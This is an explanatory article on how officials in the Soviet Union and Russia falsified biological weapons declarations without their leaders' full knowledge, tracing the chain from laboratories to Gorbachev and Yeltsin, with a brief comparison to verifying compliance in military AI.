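# Weapons declarations falsified by officials without their leaders' full knowledge

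## What is a weapons declaration, and how can an honest one be false?

A weapons declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells other states, or an international body, which weapons, facilities or activities it has or lacks. Arms control relies heavily on these statements because few governments will let a rival search their territory at will. A president, prime minister or foreign minister vouches for the declaration, but the facts in it come from the weapons establishment (the ministries, military directorates, institutes and industries that develop, make and keep the state's weapons). If people there lie to their leader, the leader can honestly make a false declaration.

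Something close to this happened in the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, in Russia under Boris Yeltsin and in Iraq under Saddam Hussein, though most of these leaders knew at least part of the truth. The same worry applies to military AI. A government may have to give others a certification, a formal statement that it is following some rule or control, and it will depend on its officials and engineers to know whether it is.

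In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal diplomatic protest accusing the Soviet Union of running a large secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union replied with a written denial, drafted mostly by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical agency that did much of the programme's research. Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov, the agency's first deputy chief, took the denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, for his signature. Karpov read it, told Alibekov he knew that none of it was true, and signed it.

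This story comes from *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of Alibekov himself, who left for the United States in 1992 and shortened his name to Alibek. The memoir is shaky on dates and on who knew what at the top. It puts the protest in late 1989 and describes the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as outside the secret. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal Soviet papers that date the protest to 14 May 1990 and show Shevardnadze taking part in discussions of the cover-up. But the same papers show Karpov handling the subject months earlier, which makes his remark believable. Nobody had deceived Karpov, but because he signed the text, it went on to Gorbachev as something the foreign ministry had approved.

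### From the laboratory to the leader

The route differs from country to country, but a declaration usually starts with the people who handle the material. A storekeeper in a depot can count shells, and a technician can read the labels on the flasks. They have the best view of the physical facts, and they can falsify those facts directly by moving a strain, relabelling a container or leaving a building off a return. What they may lack is any idea of the purpose. Soviet institutes gave their staff graded explanations: most heard that the work was civilian, some that it was defence against foreign germ weapons, and very few that it was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 people out of 4,200 had the clearance to know about offensive work. So a technician there could fill in a form honestly and describe a weapons project as vaccine research. (Igor Domaradsky, a molecular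 biologist in the programme, thought only a child could have missed the point.)

The director of the institute gathers the returns, sees the whole site, and has a large say in what outsiders will find there. By 1988, according to Alibek and Handelman, Biopreparat had a manual with a prepared answer to every question an inspector might ask, and employees had to memorise the answers. A special task force had the equivalent of $400,000 to build a cover story, including blueprints for a defence plant that did not exist. Directors did sometimes report problems to their superiors. Colonel Viktor Popov, whose institute housed the task force, warned headquarters that only the most gullible visitor would believe the giant fermenters were for making pesticides. Alibek rejected the report, and Popov resumed work on the cover story.

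A ministry or agency above the institutes combines their returns. It can see patterns that no single institute can, and it chooses how to categorise the work, which is probably the most useful power in the chain. A programme that studies plague bacteria can be declared as weapons work or as defence. In 1990 Biopreparat's drafters conceded that some activities might look suspicious and categorised all of this work as defence.

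A ministry knows only about its own work, however. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, so four honest declarations could all have omitted work that each compiler thought was another body's responsibility. The people who ran the laboratories also knew little about policy. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the main decisions.

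A committee drawn from several ministries then combines the returns into one text. The Soviet committee met at the foreign ministry under a deputy foreign minister, and by 1989 it was meeting almost every month. Its members included representatives of the army directorate in charge of germ weapons, the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production, the defence ministry and the Academy of Sciences. Such a committee can in principle catch errors, because its members can challenge one another. But the Soviet members who knew the facts belonged to the organisations under suspicion, and officially nobody had told the diplomats that a programme existed, though some of them guessed. Nikita Smidovich, a department chief who sometimes chaired the committee, once asked about a suspected weapons plant in the Kirov region. A general replied that the region had only vaccine facilities,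 and Alibek said that the plant made biopesticides. Smidovich grinned and asked them for the truth, but they did not tell him.

The foreign ministry issues the declaration and answers for it abroad. It can change the wording, but it has trouble adding facts. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry circulated a draft proposing to tell Western governments that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, near a military germ facility, was under investigation. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected. The next day Karpov withdrew the passage, blaming ambiguous wording. Hoffman found a memo in which two Central Committee staff members complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information.

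The papers that reach a leader are short, and several powerful people have already agreed on them. On 15 May 1990, the day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, answered a request from Gorbachev with a letter about the germ programme. Hoffman describes the letter's account as very selective, and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to their own president. The next day the Politburo approved directives for talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state. Zaikov had proposed them jointly with the head of the KGB, the foreign minister, the defence minister and two others, according to the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session*. A leader who receives a paper like that can approve it, ask questions, or send somebody he trusts to investigate. Approving it is by far the easiest,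 and he may see no disagreement that would prompt a question.

Orders can also change on their way down. Alibek says that in the spring of 1990 he helped to draft a four-paragraph decree for Gorbachev to sign that would end Biopreparat's offensive work. It came back in May with an extra paragraph instructing the agency to keep its facilities ready for further production, and headquarters never sent the decree to the directors of the institutes. This rests on Alibek's word, but if he is right, Gorbachev could have believed that he had closed the programme when his own decree told it to stay ready for production.

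### Correct and complete

Inspectors judge whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it declares is accurate, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the rules require. To test both, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks that declared nuclear material is where the state says it is and looks for signs of material the state never declared.

Whether a declaration is complete is much harder to check than whether its entries are correct, for a leader as well as for a foreign inspector. Someone can check an entry by visiting the listed site, but would have to search everywhere else to find out whether anything was left out. In late 1990 the Soviet government agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected sites. Biopreparat then had about forty facilities in fifteen cities. Its officials picked four, and the defence ministry offered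 none of its own. A leader who read that list would have seen four real institutes and nothing to suggest that others were missing.

The same distinction applies to newer subjects such as AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that the declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules, and then confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

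### The Biological Weapons Convention

Much of the Soviet and Russian story concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed in April 1972 and which came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. A state may still keep and grow dangerous microbes in amounts that it can justify for vaccines, protection or other peaceful ends. The same fermenter can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owners intend, and a leader could walk through an illegal laboratory and see nothing wrong. Alibek calls the vague definition of defence work an important loophole for those who wrote the 1990 denial.

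The convention still has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Britain, which proposed the treaty, had wanted on-site verification and a ban on research, but Leitenberg records that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A later attempt to add a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the member states set up a working group whose agenda includes compliance and verification. Its report was still being revised in late August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

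In place of inspections, the parties exchange annual reports, which they call confidence-building measures. They agreed on the idea in 1986 and drew up the first forms in 1987. The stated aim, which the journal article *BWC confidence building measures* quotes, was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The forms ask about

- research laboratories and national biological defence programmes (Form A)
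- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins (Form B)
- publication of results (Form C)
- laws and regulations (Form E)
- past offensive and defensive research programmes (Form F)
- vaccine production facilities (Form G)

The states deleted Form D in 2011, and a speaker at a United Nations meeting in August 2025 said that they had not changed the forms since. A state sends its report to the convention's small secretariat, and other people can read it only if that state agrees to make it public, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page.

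Nobody checks the declarations on site. Throughout Gorbachev's years in office, the Soviet reports described a purely defensive programme. Still, CBW Events notes that preparing a declaration can help a government carry out the convention. Someone in the capital has to question the ministries, which gives the government a chance to find out what they are doing. But the replies come up through the same chain as any other declaration, so officials can falsify them too.

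Iraq faced far stricter terms after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council resolution 687 required it to declare all its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear-weapons material, and international inspectors went in to check. In 2002, after years of disputed Iraqi declarations, the Council demanded a new one that was "currently accurate, full, and complete".

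### What the leader knows

According to Alibek's second-hand account, when the ambassadors brought their protest to Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Chernyaev listed three possibilities: the information was wrong, Gorbachev knew and had not told him, or neither of them knew. The list was sensible for a man caught by surprise, but it leaves out the possibility that a leader knows part of the truth. There are four situations to distinguish when a declaration turns out to be false.

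- The leader knows and lies. At the end of 1971 the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the germ weapons programme, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty against it.
- The leader knows in outline, and officials lie to him about the substance. Gorbachev knew that an illegal programme existed, but Leitenberg finds that military officials habitually lied to him.
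- The leader avoids asking. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the men who ran it, then left them in their posts and, in Leitenberg's judgement, washed his hands of the matter.
- Nobody at the top or in the chain knows. In 2014 staff clearing out a government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, although the United States had for decades counted the stock in Atlanta as its only one.

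Brezhnev plainly lied, and the case of the Maryland vials comes closest to pure good faith. Other cases fall in between, because a leader can believe one sentence of a declaration and know that the next is untrue. A leader can also be both misled and unwilling to ask, as when he suspects that his generals are lying and lets it pass. Gorbachev, Yeltsin and Saddam Hussein mostly belong among these intermediate cases, as leaders who knew the outline but not the substance, or who preferred not to ask.

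## What did Gorbachev know about the Soviet biological weapons programme?

When Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985, Soviet officers and scientists had been working on germ weapons for 57 years, and the work had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for the last ten. His officials told him some of this. The surviving papers show fairly well how much he knew in 1990, but only roughly how much he knew before then.

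### The programme he inherited

*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) traces the effort back to the 1920s. A review of the book puts the workforce at up to 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, which probably counts everyone who ever worked in the programme, so the staff at any one time would have been smaller. Alibek and Handelman describe hundreds of tons of anthrax, and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, stored for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg doubts that the weapons could have crossed the ocean. He finds that the military had tested 13 disease agents by 1990, but planned to deliver them with sprayers on medium bombers and with clusters of small bombs, which could reach Europe and China but no American state except Alaska. He found no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile.

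The stocks were arguably less important than the seven or eight factories kept ready in peacetime to produce agents. The factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make 300 tons of anthrax within eight months of an order from Moscow, according to *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011), and Leitenberg estimates that together the factories could have made thousands of tons of agents in a year. A leader who ordered the stocks destroyed but left the factories alone would give up relatively little.

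Three bodies ran the programme. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which the defence ministry set up in the early 1970s, ran the military's own institutes and directed the rest. Biopreparat did much of the research under a civilian name. Zilinskas explains that it reported to the directorate but had plausible cover, because the country already had a large industry making drugs and food supplements from microbes. The Military-Industrial Commission followed every Soviet weapon from the building of the factory to the finished product. Zilinskas thinks the germ programme could not have survived without the commission.

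The institutes gave their staff graded cover stories, which the programme called "legends". The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian to keep this believable. The "closed legend" was that the institute worked on defence against foreign germs. Only people with a special pass, the F clearance, heard the truth, and Vector had about 30 of them. Two KGB departments in each institute looked after the records and controlled all communications. Pravda reported that the convention had come into force but left out the first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons.

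Zilinskas describes extreme compartmentation, which restricted secret information to named people for a named task, so even powerful people could not get access by rank alone. Germ weapons had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because the treaty made them illegal, and even on the General Staff only a few officers knew about them. Gorbachev inherited the programme along with habits from the Brezhnev years. The Politburo had stopped routinely asking questions. Brezhnev had disliked military matters and left them to his defence minister, and the generals had learned that exaggerating American strength helped them get money.

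Most of what outsiders know about the discussions at the top comes from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a former rocket designer who joined the Central Committee staff in 1974 and kept more than 10,000 pages of internal documents. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists diaries from 1974 onwards, including notes from his later job in the defence department of Gorbachev's presidential staff. Katayev was also a participant, as one of the two staff members whose memo rebuked Karpov in January 1990. The papers contain only what he kept, and the military's own files are still closed, so a gap in the papers is weak evidence that Gorbachev knew nothing.

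### A deadline that kept moving

Central Committee papers refer to biological weapons as "special problems". According to Leitenberg, the Politburo began discussing them in November 1986. Soviet diplomats were then negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that would let foreign inspectors into Soviet sites, and the leadership realised that inspectors might find evidence of the biological weapons. The Politburo allowed about 18 months, until mid-1988, to destroy the stocks and dismantle the lines that filled the bombs. The defence ministry and Biopreparat asked for two extensions, and the deadline moved into 1990. Leitenberg thinks the destruction did not begin until late 1989.

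Even on paper, the plan covered only the stocks. Advanced research continued, and so did production, which officials expected to go on until the middle of 1991.

Leitenberg says that the Politburo documents prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme. Hoffman, who published several of Katayev's papers, is more cautious and describes Gorbachev's role before May 1990 as unclear. Their views are closer than they look. Gorbachev led the Politburo while its members were setting deadlines for destroying germ weapons, so he almost certainly knew the weapons existed. It is much less certain how closely he followed the matter afterwards, or whether anyone told him why the deadline kept moving.

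Gorbachev's colleagues certainly heard a good deal about the programme. On 27 July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency, addressed a Politburo commission, and Katayev took notes. Kalinin called germ weapons the poor man's atom bomb. By his figures, what cost $2,000 with conventional weapons cost $800 with nuclear weapons, $60 with chemical weapons and $1 with germ weapons. The Politburo had begun to discuss getting rid of the stocks more than two and a half years earlier, but Kalinin was still recommending the weapons to the country's leaders because they were cheap. Nobody on the commission can have thought that Biopreparat made only vaccines. But a commission sits a step below the general secretary, so the notes are good evidence about the men around Gorbachev and only indirect evidence about him.

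In its annual reports, the Soviet Union was still telling foreign governments that all the work was defensive, but Washington did not believe it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, an illustrated booklet from about 1986, set out the American view in public, and American diplomats had repeatedly asked Moscow about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In August 1988 Soviet officials supplied some information about the military institute there. In December they corrected the location they had given, and the U.S. State Department (1989) acknowledged the correction in a cable. The corrected location may well have been right, but the official explanation of the outbreak, that people had eaten tainted meat, was still false.

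### A defector and a quarrel

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went abroad to a scientific conference and defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Leitenberg and Hoffman both give October.) Pasechnik told the British how large the programme was and that its scientists were engineering new strains of disease, and the British told the Americans.

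According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik also said that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty, and that he had repeatedly tried to move some of it to civilian purposes. A defector has reasons to present himself this way, but if he was telling the truth, secrecy had kept even the head of one of the main institutes unaware of the violation.

President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989 and did not raise the biological weapons programme. Officials in Moscow who knew what Pasechnik could reveal were already preparing for questions. An internal note of 19 December records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, though its author hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

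The foreign and defence ministries then quarrelled over Sverdlovsk. The foreign ministry's draft of 5 January 1990, which went to 15 people, included a passage on the outbreak and proposed exchanging some information about germ weapons with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, refused, writing that there had been no accident at the Sverdlovsk compound and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons.

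Yazov's first reason was untrue. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Russian and American researchers later concluded that the spores had escaped from the military site, in an epidemic that killed 68 people. His second reason was accurate, because honest information in 1990 would have exposed fifteen years of false statements. He wanted the false statements to continue. Karpov gave way on 11 January, so a minister and a few officials settled the matter in six days. Because the text was a draft Central Committee resolution, the country's leaders would presumably have had to decide whether to tell the truth about Sverdlovsk if Karpov had held out.

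### Fourteen May and after

The British ambassador, Rodric Braithwaite, and the US ambassador, Jack Matlock, delivered the joint démarche, or formal protest, on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but the archived papers support the May date. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, took detailed notes of what the ambassadors told him, and Zaikov responded in a letter the next day. The British and US governments wanted to settle the matter quietly.

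Zaikov sent the letter, about three pages long, to both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze. In it he admitted that the programme existed and wrote that by 1985 it had produced 12 "recipes" (germ-weapon formulations) and the means of using them. Leitenberg counts 13 tested agents by 1990, so the number Gorbachev received was roughly accurate.

In Hoffman's judgement, Zaikov gave Gorbachev a selective account of both the programme's history and its current work. He also told him, falsely, that the Americans were doing the same thing. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, but the FBI and the US Army used a double agent until the middle of 1971 to persuade Moscow that secret American work was continuing. Leitenberg found no trace of this deception in the Central Committee papers and concludes that it made no difference, while Hoffman considers the question open. Gorbachev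 repeated Zaikov's claim to Western leaders, saying he had heard that they were the ones with a programme.

The instructions for the talks with Baker, which the Politburo approved on 16 May, include a short passage on biological weapons near the end. In the text that the National Security Archive published, the Soviet side was to praise the consultations already under way, promise to remove "existing concerns" before the convention's review conference in September 1991, and offer an agreement on greater openness. The text does not mention the ambassadors' accusation. Zaikov had signed the covering note for these instructions on the same day as his letter, so he was proposing openness about a programme that he had just described to Gorbachev and that could not have continued if it were disclosed.

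On 17 May, two days after the date of Zaikov's letter to Shevardnadze, Baker and Shevardnadze drove to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also had one of the military's germ institutes. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper setting out what the Americans knew about the programme. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but that he would check.

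At Camp David on 2 June, Bush confronted Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had revealed. The National Security Archive's *Washington/Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) notes that this conversation is missing from both the American memorandum and the excerpt published by the Gorbachev Foundation. In Soviet accounts, Bush raised the matter gently and said more than once that he was not sure. Gorbachev said that he did not know and would find out.

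Six days later, and 24 days after Zaikov's letter, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told Gorbachev that she had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction," he answered. He admitted that the facilities existed and denied only their alleged purpose, an answer that resembled the closed legend the institutes used on their own staff.

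Karpov had meanwhile signed a written denial, for which the Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat shared responsibility, that described all the suspicious work as defensive. The arms officials' account for the president therefore included 12 weapons, while their account for the ambassadors included none.

Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. On 27 and 30 July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to write the answer that the foreign minister would give in Irkutsk on 1 August. A draft and the final text survive, and both state that nothing in the Soviet Union at present breaches the convention and that "We have no biological weapons". *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), the draft, adds that the political leadership has looked into compliance. The officials strengthened the denial in the final version, headed *Biological weapons*, by adding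 that the leadership had also taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure that everyone complied. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, writing that "Lying is always unproductive" and calling it an unpleasant story that he did not intend to tell.

Gorbachev had also offered visits to any site the Americans had named. After months of bargaining, British and American experts visited only four institutes, all chosen by Biopreparat, in January 1991. Their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing, and according to Hoffman they left more suspicious than when they arrived. The Spectator (1993) reported that, after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Russian foreign ministry confirmed that the research had taken place at institutes in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo.

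After the visits, foreigners who had been inside the laboratories contradicted Gorbachev's officials, and he could have asked his own people about it. When Baker told him on 15 March 1991 that there was a colossal Soviet programme, he asked, "Maybe all this is fantasy?" Baker said the Americans did not think so. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme. At the review conference in September 1991, the Soviet Union was still submitting material on its compliance, according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

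### The decree of May 1990

If Alibek is right about the decree he helped to draft, Gorbachev had by then already tried to stop the offensive work, but the added paragraph about staying ready for production defeated the purpose of his order. Officials could show the decree to foreigners as proof that the programme was over while still using it to authorise factory directors to continue.

Alibek is the only witness to the decree, and his chronology is inconsistent with the record. He says the Western protest arrived in late 1989, months before the decree, but it came on 14 May 1990. If he really was drafting the decree that spring, he began before the protest, so the decree cannot have been a response to it. Pasechnik's defection would be a better explanation. The closest support from another source is the sentence in Shevardnadze's final text about "special decisions" and instructions to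 the authorities. Such a decree would fit that sentence, but officials inventing reassurances for Baker could have written it without one.

Alibek describes the extra paragraph as sabotage, but it may have been less of a trick than he thought. Since November 1986 the leadership had planned to destroy the stocks and keep the rest of the programme, and a decree that stopped Biopreparat's offensive work while preserving the factories would have followed that plan closely. Alibek lacked the clearance to follow the leadership's decisions, so he was in a poor position to know this. Someone may have slipped the paragraph past Gorbachev, or Gorbachev may have read it, recognised the existing policy and signed.

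### Misled, lying or in charge?

The claim that Gorbachev was misled has support beyond his defenders. Even Leitenberg, who is sure that Gorbachev lied, accepts that the military habitually lied to him, and Hoffman reads Zaikov's letter the same way. By one count only four men knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. If that is right, Gorbachev depended for information about the programme on the three men who shared the secret with him. If Alibek's second-hand story is true, Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser and closest aide, seems to have been as surprised as anyone by the ambassadors' protest, so Gorbachev could not have used him to check what the other three said. Shevardnadze also had to press for information before he met Baker.

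Although officials misled Gorbachev about details, he lied about the main point. After 15 May 1990 he had a letter that described a weapons programme, yet he told Bush that he did not know of one, told Thatcher that the facilities were used for something else, and suggested to Baker that the Americans had imagined it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that he knew and denied it, and the dates support this. They also credit him with trying to end the programme, which is compatible with lying about it, since a leader has an obvious motive to hide something illegal until it is gone.

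Alibek goes further, saying that Gorbachev himself approved an expansion of the programme in a five-year plan for the second half of the 1980s. There is a little support for this. Zilinskas quotes the head of a leading Soviet-era biology institute, who said that the work had proceeded under three joint decrees of the party and the government, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. Gorbachev took office in March 1985, so the third decree may have been his or his predecessor's. Biopreparat did grow in size and importance in the following years. One of Hoffman's nine possible explanations for Gorbachev's conduct is that he wanted something in reserve to counter the American plan for a missile shield in space.

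A signature on a five-year plan would show that Gorbachev authorised the money, but not that he understood its purpose, since the Soviet system described this work in terms of vaccines and defence. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy the stocks, which is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev being enthusiastic about germ weapons. But research probably expanded while the leadership was moving away from stockpiles.

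Several of Hoffman's other explanations concern Gorbachev's political weakness. By 1990 he was losing control of the economy, the Baltic republics and eastern Europe. Matlock wrote in a cable that spring that he looked less like a man in control than "an embattled leader", and Baker reported that the German question alone was overloading him. Gorbachev had persuaded the generals to give up tens of thousands of tanks and a large part of the nuclear arsenal, and may not have wanted another fight with them over a programme the public had never heard of. The British and American governments did not want to weaken him either, which is partly why they kept their protests private. His weakness may explain why he did not force the issue, but it does not make it more likely that he was unaware of the programme.

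Gorbachev almost certainly knew from November 1986 that the Soviet Union had stocks of germ weapons it was not supposed to have, though this is inferred from his position as head of the Politburo. On 15 May 1990 Zaikov told him that there had been a programme, that it had yielded a dozen weapons and that the military had the means to use them. There is no comparable proof that anyone told him how large Biopreparat was, or that offensive research was continuing. The only evidence that he knew about the factories on standby is Alibek's extra paragraph. A colleague had told him something false about American activities, and he may well have believed it.

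Some of his government's denials were therefore more dishonest than others. When Shevardnadze said in August 1990 that there were no biological weapons, the stocks were being destroyed, and Gorbachev may have thought they were already gone. Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the statement that no current activity broke the convention, but he seems to have had no great wish to check it. He had known for ten months that the programme was real when he asked Baker in March 1991 whether it was all fantasy.

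## Why did Yeltsin's orders not produce a true declaration?

Boris Yeltsin began by admitting to the germ weapons programme that Mikhail Gorbachev had denied. On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, he met James Baker in Moscow. Baker recalls in his memoirs, quoted in *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2023), that Yeltsin said Moscow had deceived the West about the programme. Yeltsin also said that Russia would dismantle it within a month, and that international inspectors could then have full access to "the site". The programme had 40 to 50 sites, so either Baker simplified the remark or Yeltsin did not yet know how much he was promising.

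Yeltsin had sources of information outside the weapons establishment. He had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party when anthrax escaped there in 1979, and the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology*, an index of papers about the outbreak, lists two letters sent to him in 1991. Late that year one of his deputies gave him a good report on the programme, and the Americans gave his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum about it.

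In January 1992 Valentin Yevstigneyev, the general who headed the 15th Directorate, and Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, advised Yeltsin to keep the programme. Yeltsin promised Western leaders that he would close it and dismiss the officials in charge.

On 28 February, when the one-month deadline he had promised Baker expired, Yeltsin set up a presidential committee for the problems of the chemical and biological weapons conventions. He gave the chair to General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who had opposed the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons since 1989. Oleg Ignatiev, who had dealt with germ weapons at the Military-Industrial Commission since the early 1980s, moved to the committee. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that many of the officers who had presided over the Soviet programme gained control of both this body and the new biological defence programme. Hardly anyone else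 had the clearance or knew which buildings to look in, so there was a case for using them, but it meant that Yeltsin would learn about the programme mostly from men who wanted to keep it.

Yeltsin signed the ban on 11 April 1992. Its title, "On ensuring implementation of international obligations in the field of biological weapons", does not indicate that Russia had been breaking those obligations. A journalist at Izvestiya worked it out. According to the CBW Events catalogue, Izvestiya ran a headline on 27 April saying that the ban meant work had been under way "And We Were Deceived". Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed he could abolish the programme by decree.

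### The report on past programmes

Some months after the decree, Russia filed its Form F, which the parties had added to their annual exchange in 1991. According to Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), Russia admitted in the form to offensive research at several institutes, including three that had presented only their cover stories to British and American visitors in January 1991, and said that all of this research had stopped on the day of the decree.

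The declaration's dates were its weakest part. The form asks only about the period since 1 January 1946, so Russia could leave out the programme's first 18 years within the rules, but the end date is harder to excuse. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, said in September 1992 that banned activities had continued "from 1946 until March 1992" and that the president's decree had ended them. Yeltsin did not sign the decree until 11 April. A few weeks may not matter much, but the officials who knew when the work stopped, if it had stopped, had evidently not given the foreign ministry a consistent answer.

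Russia also said little about production. In September it told the British and Americans that it had dismantled "experimental technological lines" for making agents and closed the testing facility. Western researchers and defectors described something much larger, a network of standby factories.

The declaration form was partly to blame. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, argues in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the form requires only an account of research and development, which is too little to judge how large a programme was or what it achieved. A state could answer every question without giving any tonnages. Russia's declaration fell short even of this standard. In September Russia agreed to clarify what it had written, and all three governments agreed to consider a confidential exchange about past programmes that their declarations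 had not recorded in detail. Diplomats are unlikely to have put this in a joint text if they had found the Russian report satisfactory.

The foreign ministry delivered the report, but the facts can only have come from the defence ministry and Biopreparat, whose senior officials had just advised the president to carry on. Berdennikov more or less admitted that his ministry did not know what Biopreparat was doing. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he told Urban. "So what can we do?"

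Months after Russia had admitted its offensive biological weapons research in a formal declaration, the head of one of the sites was still repeating the old cover story. In December 1992 Urban visited the St Petersburg institute that Vladimir Pasechnik had directed before he defected. The new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, said that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons. Even when Urban told him that officials in Moscow had already confirmed its role in offensive research, Sventitsky would not discuss it. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe him.

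### "Without his knowledge"

By August 1992 new defectors had told the British and Americans that the work was continuing. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, for the US State Department, wrote privately to Kozyrev. (Urban, who obtained the letter, dates it to 24 August, and Kelly to 22 August.) They said they feared parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". They also said work was under way to allow industrial production of a plague strain that could withstand cold, heat and 16 antibiotics.

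Their phrase about Yeltsin's knowledge may have been an honest assessment, but it was also polite, because it let them accuse Russia of breaking the treaty without accusing the president they supported. The phrase could not stay true for long, because Yeltsin responded by ordering an investigation of the St Petersburg institute and so knew the allegation from then on.

Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and on 14 September issued what became known as the Trilateral Statement. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research. It said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes, cut their research budget by 30 per cent and dissolved the defence ministry department responsible for offensive work. The ministry had replaced it with a department for radiological, chemical and biological defence. Yevstigneyev, who had run the offensive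 programme, moved to the new department. Izvestiya's *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth* (1998) described him as a deputy chief on its biological side and credited him with personally supervising the destruction of the old laboratories and production lines, which made him the chief witness to the programme's end.

Russia also agreed to visits. Kelly summarises the promise as access to any non-military biological site at any time, while Leitenberg reads the document as committing Russia to open the defence ministry's laboratories too. The two sides spent most of the next three years on the question of access to those laboratories.

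A commission of senior Russian academics first investigated the institute in St Petersburg, meeting from 18 to 21 November 1992 with British and American observers. According to Kelly, the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on, and the representatives of Biopreparat and the health and defence ministries did very little. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at present. The observers were dismayed by the work they saw there and by how superficial the inquiry had been. Yeltsin had ordered the inquiry himself, and he could now pass on its reassuring conclusion.

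### How the visits ended

British and American teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Each round allowed only four sites, and Russian officials defined a site by its legal owner. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors were worried about other organisations on the same grounds, but the Russians would open those buildings only if the visitors gave up another site. Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all had features that made little sense for civilian work, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for machines to fill weapons. The teams saw clear signs that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty after 1975, but could not establish whether Russia was still breaking it.

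Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return. In February 1994 its experts went to two plants owned by Pfizer, the American drug company, and to a government animal disease laboratory, and in March to Evans Medical in Liverpool. They suspected Evans, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, of making anthrax. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. The visits turned American drug companies against inspections, and Kelly gives this as one reason why the United States rejected a verification protocol in 2001.

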